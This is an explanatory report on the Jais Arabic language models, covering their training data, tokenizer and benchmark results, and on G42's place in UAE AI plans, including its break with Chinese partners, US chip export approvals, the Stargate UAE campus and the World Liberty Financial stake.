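More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but developers had far less text to train on in Arabic than in English, where collections of up to two trillion tokens were available in 2023. The Jais team gathered 55 billion tokens of Arabic from web pages, news, about 6,500 books, Wikipedia and United Nations documents. About 22 billion of those tokens came from an open collection by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

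To get more Arabic text, the team machine-translated English Wikipedia articles and books, then repeated the enlarged Arabic collection 1.6 times during training. The table gives the amounts in billions of tokens.

| Text | Collected | With translations | With repetition | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55 | 72 | 116 | 29% |
| English | 232 | 232 | 232 | 59% |
| Program code | 46 | 46 | 46 | 12% |

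About a quarter of the 72 billion Arabic tokens in Jais's training data were translated from English. Such text teaches a model Arabic but little about Arab history or customs.

English made up most of the training data because there was too little Arabic text to train a model of the size the team wanted. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule of thumb, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so Jais, with 13 billion parameters, needed roughly 260 billion tokens. Sahu and colleagues estimated that their Arabic text would suit a model of 6 to 7 billion parameters. That estimate looks generous, since 72 billion Arabic tokens would suit a model of only 3.6 billion parameters under the same rule.

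They then tested whether English text could make up for the shortage of Arabic text. They trained models of several sizes on different mixtures of the two languages and measured how well each predicted Arabic text that was not in its training data. Adding English worsened the Arabic predictions of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters but improved those of models with 6.7 and 13 billion. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. This is probably the paper's most useful finding for other languages with little text, because it suggests that a large enough model carries over what it learns from one language to another.

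A model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. A list made mainly from English breaks Arabic words into single letters, and the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, needed an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word. The Jais team built a list of 84,992 tokens from equal amounts of Arabic and English, which reduced the average to 1.05. Jais was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, so each could hold about 1,950 Arabic words, compared with about 490 using GPT-2's tokenizer. Using fewer tokens per word also reduces the computation needed to train and run a model.

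### How Jais compared with the models of 2023

The team made a second version, Jais-chat, by training Jais further on about 10 million examples of instructions and answers, nearly 4 million of them in Arabic. They tested both versions on questions about general knowledge, common sense, misinformation and bias. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for some of the models compared.

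| Model | Parameters | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-chat | 13 billion | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| Jais | 13 billion | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| BLOOMz | 7.1 billion | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| mT0-xxl | 13 billion | 40.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2-chat | 13 billion | 38.1 | 57.7 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 35.9 | 54.7 |
| Random guessing | – | 33.6 | 36.6 |

BLOOMz and mT0 are multilingual models, and Llama 2 comes from Meta. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that is also in Abu Dhabi but is not part of G42.

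Jais-chat had a clear lead in Arabic, though it scored only about 15 points above guessing. The tests may somewhat overstate that lead. The developers ran them, and most of the Arabic questions were translated from English by the same in-house system that had translated part of the training text, which may have given Jais an advantage over its rivals. However, human translators prepared one of the largest tests, and two smaller ones were originally written in Arabic. In English, Jais-chat came within half a point of Llama 2-chat after training on far less English text, but so did BLOOMz, with about half as many parameters.

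In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the models' Arabic answers to 80 open questions. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each scored about 400 points higher than Jais-chat, out of a possible 4,000. Jais-chat was almost level with them on writing but much weaker on mathematics and programming.

### From Jais to Jais 2

A 30-billion-parameter version of Jais followed in November 2023. In August 2024 the developers released a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They adapted the largest from Llama 2 instead of training it from scratch.

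Jais 2 has versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the same three organisations trained both from scratch. *Jais 2* (2026), the team's technical report, describes training on 624 billion Arabic tokens, nearly nine times as many as in 2023, and about 1.6 trillion tokens of general web text, mathematics and code. For the first Jais, the team discarded documents with even a little noise, such as stray web code. This time it cleaned such documents and discarded only those that were mostly noise. It also added poetry, literature, religious and scientific texts, and about 600 million tokens in 17 varieties of dialect. The vocabulary grew to 150,272 pieces. The team trained the models on up to 64 CS-2 machines and ran the last stage on Nvidia chips.

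The developers report that Jais 2 leads the open models they tested on two Arabic benchmarks, the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard and AraGen. The leaderboard is the more independent of the two, because Inception helped to create AraGen. A lead among open models does not show how Jais 2 compares with the strongest closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Inception42 has committed to supplying OpenAI's models for five years, which suggests that they are the better choice for general office work. Jais 2 is more likely to suit clients who want to run and adapt a model themselves, or for whom dialect, poetry or religious texts matter most.

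## What does G42 do for the UAE state, and why did it turn to the United States?

G42 builds and runs much of the computing infrastructure for the UAE's AI plans in government and industry. In its early years it used Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese companies. It turned to the United States because the best AI chips came from American companies, above all Nvidia, and the US government could block their sale to G42.

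### The state's plans and G42's part in them

The UAE announced a national AI strategy and appointed a minister of state for AI in October 2017, the year before G42's founding. The strategy covered fields such as transport, health, energy and education. Abu Dhabi has its own, more specific digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion). The emirate aims to have an "AI-native" government by 2027, with all its systems on a sovereign cloud and more than 200 AI applications in use. The federal government announced a two-year goal for AI agents in April 2026.

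G42 supplies technology to both the Abu Dhabi government and the UAE's federal government. TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for public services, runs partly on AI software from G42 and Microsoft. Core42 and Microsoft provide the emirate's sovereign cloud, and Core42 has a separate agreement to supply a cloud for the Central Bank of the UAE, a federal body. Khazna provides data centres. A government that keeps its records, software and computing with one group would find it hard to switch, so a chip shortage at G42 would quickly affect the state too.

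MGX invests, mostly in other people's companies, such as TikTok's American business, of which it acquired 15% in January 2026. G42 builds and operates computing infrastructure, while Abu Dhabi's AI council, on which Xiao sits, makes policy. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs all three, so he can take part in deciding that Abu Dhabi needs more computing, in financing it and in building it. This speeds up decisions but leaves few people in a position to object.

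### The break with China

G42 had worked with Sinopharm and BGI during the pandemic, and it held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It also bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a company Xiao had already signed an agreement with while at Pegasus. The Huawei equipment was probably the most serious problem for chip exports, because Huawei's engineers might need access to buildings that also held American chips.

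In 2023 the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than 20 years at the agency, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust G42 with advanced technology. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Gannon ultimately helped the Emiratis address Washington's concerns about China. His assignment suggests the US government had not ruled out supplying G42.

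The pressure became public in late November 2023, when the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pushed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies (summarised in Fortune, 2023). The officials feared that American technology would reach China through the UAE. They spoke anonymously, and the intelligence behind their concern remains classified.

Xiao gave way within about ten days. Fortune (2023) reported on 7 December that G42 would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware and wind down its relations with other Chinese partners. Xiao told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides.

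In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to consider trade restrictions on G42. His letter alleged that Xiao was affiliated with companies supporting China's military and that G42 itself worked with China's military and intelligence services. G42 denied the allegations. The claim about Xiao is hard to weigh without knowing which posts he held and when, because an affiliation can mean anything from control of a company to an old directorship.

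Of the possible restrictions, G42 had most reason to fear being put on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Commerce often refuses those licences, so a listing could have cut G42 off from Nvidia altogether.

In February 2024 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had sold all its investments in China and no longer needed a presence there. Five months later Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken on G42's China fund. The Senate Banking Democrats cite this as a sign that G42 tried to obscure its Chinese ties instead of ending them. Bloomberg has also listed Lunate among the businesses that Tahnoon oversees. Xiao's statement can still be accurate, since G42 itself no longer held the shares, but if Tahnoon oversees Lunate, the sale distanced him from the Chinese companies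 much less than it distanced G42. For chip security, G42's change of suppliers matters more than who owns the shares, because a minority stake in ByteDance gives nobody in China access to an Abu Dhabi data centre.

A more serious allegation came out later. Citing an October 2025 Financial Times article, the same Democrats write that US intelligence caught G42 providing American technology that China used to improve its missiles. The article's headline, however, refers to "UAE technology". The difference matters because US export law would apply much more clearly to American technology, and the intelligence is not public.

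### The terms of Microsoft's investment

Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, two months after Xiao's statement about the sales. According to TNW, G42 accepted audits, moved computing work to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and removed Huawei equipment from its operations. The deal also came with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, in what Microsoft described as the first binding agreement of its kind. Neither company has published that agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what penalty G42 would face for breaking it.

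The move to Azure made G42's computing easier to control from abroad than if the company owned the chips. A company that rents computing from Microsoft never takes possession of the chips, and Microsoft can suspend a customer who breaks the rules.

Some experts in Washington saw such deals as a way to win over countries that would otherwise work with both powers. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the American think tank CSIS, calls these countries "swing states" and treats the American lead in chips as the main inducement. President Joe Biden and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed reached an agreement on AI cooperation in September 2024, so the rapprochement was well under way before Trump returned to office.

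### How G42 got permission to buy chips

American export law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence for each sale of advanced chips to a foreign buyer. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of chips going to the UAE and many other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it on 13 May 2025, before the caps took effect. Sales to Emirati buyers still needed licences, because the UAE remained in a group of countries that Commerce monitored because of concerns about missile technology.

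Two days later Trump and Sheikh Mohamed attended the unveiling of a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the planned size as five gigawatts, with a first phase of one gigawatt, and puts G42 at the head of a consortium with American partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE. A preliminary agreement provided for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which G42 would get a fifth and American companies most of the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

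Critics in Congress thought China might still benefit, because someone could ship the chips onwards or a Chinese company could rent their computing power over the internet. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House select committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" and recalled the committee's earlier warnings about G42 (Fortune, 2025).

The agreement did not bring G42 any chips at first. In October 2025 the United States cleared exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating with the Commerce Department. A G42 spokesperson said the group could safely "house — and own" the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Without its own chips, G42 would mainly have rented data center space to American cloud companies.

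The US Commerce Department gave G42 its first large authorisation on 19 November 2025, for the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the May plan. A standard rack of 72 such chips draws around 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 would use nearly 70 megawatts before cooling. If the department was counting Nvidia's two-chip units, which are also called GB300, the power draw would be double. Either way, filling the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would probably also require chips that American tenants import under their own permissions.

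G42 promised to run the chips under controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes in a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules. If the system records who the real customers are, it would address remote access, the harder of the two routes to police. The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to write the standards by which Washington will judge it.

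### The July 2026 rule and its limits

On 10 July 2026 Commerce went much further and made G42 and Core42 approved entities, which need no individual licences for advanced AI chips. The UAE's government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, received the same treatment. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the official reasons were the UAE's help against Iran, its role in the US-Israeli strikes that began in February, and its trade with and investment in the United States. An analysis in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes G42's new access as "near-unfettered" and adds that disputes within the administration had stalled chip exports and that Emirati leaders were growing frustrated.

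Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that there is no publicly stated limit on the quantity of chips. The limits concern who may receive them and for how long. The Federal Register text requires the final recipient and every end user of a shipment to be on the approved list. Stargate UAE meets this requirement because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list. The government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors, and most other buyers in the UAE still need licences.

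G42 and Core42 may receive only computing items, whereas the American companies and the UAE government can use a broader exemption that covers some military, satellite and security equipment. Separate bans on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, about nine months after it began, unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. To avoid applying again, they must become "U.S. companies" by then, a term the rule does not define. If they reapply, the Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. G42's reported talks about selling a majority stake to American companies make most sense as a response to this deadline. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so lenders will want to know that its owner can still buy chips in the second year.

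### What G42 has built so far

No public report up to late October 2026 shows the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE operating. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to start before the end of the year. Reuters in September and EconoTimes on 26 October still described the 200 megawatts as due in 2026. The table lists this construction separately from plans and from an agreement abroad.

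| Project | Capacity | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 megawatts | Under construction, due in 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 megawatts | Part of the same building project |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | 4,000 megawatts | Planned, probably across several sites |
| Computing facility in Greece | Undisclosed | Agreement signed, no site announced |

The one-gigawatt Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that it could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. Oracle is a partner in the project, so it has an interest in that claim. American companies will use much of the computing capacity themselves or sell it on, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

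The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of Stargate UAE. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with added protection.

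G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review, which does not contradict the sources' account. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. Spreading the sites out would make the whole network harder to destroy, but each site would need its own power, cooling and defences.

Abroad, G42 has announced more projects than it has built. On 22 October 2026 the group and five of its companies signed agreements with Greek partners. Khazna would develop a computing facility and Core42 would supply the machines. But G42 had named no site, capacity or cost, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Explores Proposed Greek AI Factory as Terms Remain Open*. The project still needed final contracts and regulatory approvals.

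### World Liberty Financial

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, not G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026, and most of the known details come from its investigation. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and Witkoff family entities at least $31 million. Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty, was about to become Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

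Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman joined World Liberty's board after the purchase. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. G42's leaders were thus helping to run a business partly owned by the president's family while G42 needed American export licences.

MGX gave World Liberty a second source of income in May 2025, when it used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. Until then, the issuer keeps the interest on the dollars it holds. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that. MGX is a state investment company that Tahnoon chairs, so the $2 billion was probably not his personal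 money, although the Senate Democrats describe MGX as his own company.

In their June 2026 report, the Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the January purchase, including the end of the chip caps, the campus agreement and the authorisation for 35,000 chips. They argue that the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The White House denied any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's children manage his assets through a trust. World Liberty denied that the sale was connected to chip policy. At the congressional hearing in February, Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, on the grounds that the administration wants to export American AI chips.

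The dates show that Tahnoon had a financial tie to the president's family while his company was seeking government approvals, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it influenced anyone. The dates do not show that the officials who made the decisions knew of the purchase or would have decided differently without it.

Some of the history counts against a simple exchange. Ending the chip caps helped many countries besides the UAE. Commerce authorised 35,000 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company, on the same day. In October 2025, nine months after the purchase, Washington was still excluding G42 from its chip approvals. The war with Iran also gave the administration a strategic reason to reward the UAE in 2026.

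The July rule's treatment of MGX is harder to explain by general policy. Commerce says in one sentence that it intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE, and it gives no reason specific to the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The department's internal records on how that sentence was written would be better evidence than the dates.
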